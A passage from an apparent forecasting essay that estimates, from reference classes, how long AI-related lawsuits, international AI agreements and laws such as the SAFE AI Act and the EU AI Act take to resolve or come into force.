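|---|---|---|---|
| On filing | August 2027 | September 2029 | April 2033 |
| After six months without an ending | April 2028 | December 2031 | September 2035 |
| After the judge refuses to dismiss the case | September 2029 | July 2032 | March 2038 |

Six uneventful months move the median by more than two years. That is probably too much, because judges seldom rule on a request to dismiss a large case so quickly. If most early dismissals come later in the year, six months without one is weak evidence, and the forecast should stay near the first row. The lack of a settlement is even weaker evidence, since hardly anyone expected one by then. A judge's refusal to dismiss the case would be much stronger evidence.

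The ranges are wide and the inputs rough. Raising the assumed share of suits dismissed early from a third to a half would cut the median duration, as estimated at filing, to about a year. But a lawyer or campaigner who predicts that the suit will be over by the end of 2027 should be able to explain why it will go faster than these estimates.

The temporary halt the nonprofits most want could come earlier, or not at all. A judge blocked the bacteria experiment eight months after the suit began, and another judge stopped further planting of the alfalfa after about thirteen months, but the physicists at the Large Hadron Collider never had to stop.

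### Official deadlines for AI rules

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The deadline is more a demand than a forecast, and even a leader who expected talks to take longer might name an early date to get them started. Judging by the record, finishing within a year is possible but unusual.

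| Agreement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986, formal talks begin | September 1987, signing | 9 months |
| UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024, leaders agree to create it | August 2025, General Assembly sets its terms | 11 months |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | April 2022, talks begin | May 2024, adoption | 25 months |
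| EU AI Act | April 2021, Commission's proposal | August 2024, law in force | 39 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953, President Eisenhower's proposal | July 1957, statute in force | 44 months |

The ozone agreement and the UN's AI panel, the two quick cases, had advantages. Governments had already signed a general treaty on the ozone layer in 1985, and only a few companies made most of the chemicals that damage it. The AI panel gives scientific advice and cannot inspect anyone. The atomic agency, which does inspect, is the closest match to independent oversight and took the longest.

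The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US law, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. That period would begin only if Congress passed the bill, which was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

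The delay a law allows before it takes effect tends to grow. The EU gave itself 24 months to prepare its rules for high-risk systems, and the Commission's proposal would make it 40, an overrun of two thirds. Colorado passed an AI law in May 2024 that was due to take effect in about 20 months, and the first postponement added five more. The same percentage overruns would turn 18 months into between 22 and 30. Two laws are a tiny sample, but they support Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion to predict the overrun when the projects have little in common. The planning fallacy also applies more directly here than to a lawsuit, because officials are predicting how long their own preparations will take. Lobbying makes the overrun larger, since a company that dislikes a rule can gain a year by persuading legislators that nobody is ready.

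### Whether fast-moving AI forces quicker settlements

Some people will object that these reference classes come from slower industries. An AI model can be out of date within a year, so a company gains little by spending five years defending the right to sell one. A rule that takes a government five years to write may describe products nobody uses. Both sides should therefore prefer a quick deal. AI can also draft legal papers and search documents in hours, which removes some of the delay. Five of the ten disputes in the table ended within five months, which fits this argument.

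In the war of attrition, however, the expected length is V / (2c), where V is the value of the prize and c is what each side loses per day by waiting. If AI doubles both, the expected length stays the same. Many disputes are also about questions that outlast any particular AI model. Authors and AI companies are fighting over whether training on copyrighted books is legal, which will matter for every later model too. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about who decides how the military uses AI, and a newer version of Claude would not settle that.

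Rapid technical progress can prolong a standoff. Each new Nvidia chip designed for China reopened the argument about where to set the export limit. A government may also prefer to wait until the disputed product is obsolete, and a company can replace it and fight the next complaint.

The authors' suit against Anthropic is the best case for expecting a quick settlement, but the speed of AI had little to do with it. In July 2025 the judge allowed the authors to sue on behalf of the owners of nearly half a million books that Anthropic had obtained from pirate libraries. Damages could in theory have reached $150,000 a book, or more than $70 billion in total, and the trial was to begin in December. Anthropic agreed to settle within six weeks of that ruling because the potential loss was huge and the trial date was firm.

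Most of the quick endings in the table came when a party was losing customers, staff or a market every day, or faced a loss it might not survive. In the slow cases, the companies kept selling their products during the legal dispute. The November suit belongs with the slow cases for now. If the judge ordered a temporary halt to new models, the companies would start losing money daily, and the forecast should become much shorter, or at least give much higher odds of an early appeal or settlement.
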